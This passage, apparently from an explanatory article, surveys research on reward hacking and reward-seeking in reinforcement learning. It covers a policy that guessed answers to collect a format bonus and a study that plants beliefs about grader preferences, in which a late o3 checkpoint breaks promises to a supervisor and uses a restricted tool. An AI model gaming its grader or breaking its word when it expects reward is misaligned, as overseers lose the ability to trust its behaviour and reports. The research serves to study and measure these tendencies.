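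They tested the change in two otherwise identical runs. Accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% without division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it, and the run without division scored higher at every comparison. Weng and colleagues also turned off division in their rubric experiments. Without division, rare successes lose some of their extra weight, but that weight is useful only if the judge recognises them reliably.

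The search policy had also exploited a bonus for giving a final answer in the right format by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A policy could still make two irrelevant searches and answer from memory, so they checked the recorded attempts for this.

### Does training teach models to seek approval?

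Removing such loopholes one at a time doesn't show whether the policy has learned to do the task or to satisfy the grader, because both can produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

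*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without any thought of a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader wants good behaviour.

To measure the tendency, they change the model's beliefs about what the grader likes and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They change these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that describe the grader's preferences as fact. Telling the model the preferences in a prompt doesn't work well, because capable models often suspect a test.

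A single set of documents would be hard to interpret. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may simply assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of the model. The first learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second learns the reverse. The grader gap is

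$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader against the other party.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities without any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership held opposite views on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

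| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

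They tested the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of the same model to hack its rewards. That version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Redwood also trained Kimi K2.5 in a similar way, but the effect was much smaller, which fits other evidence that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

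The documents may affect the results. Both sets made the early o3 checkpoint break far fewer promises than before, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues balanced the length and tone of the two sets but couldn't rule out other differences that favour one party. The o3 run was also capabilities training, so the study doesn't directly test what models learn from a preference reward model like those in R1 and Rufus-Air.

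*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the result by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. It found no increase in reward-seeking.

This is evidence against the idea that verifiable rewards always make a model seek its grader's approval. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently, and the tendency may need more reinforcement learning or a model that knows more about how it is trained. Public checkpoints from other training runs would help separate these explanations, but the late-stage checkpoints of the most heavily trained models are mostly available only to their developers.
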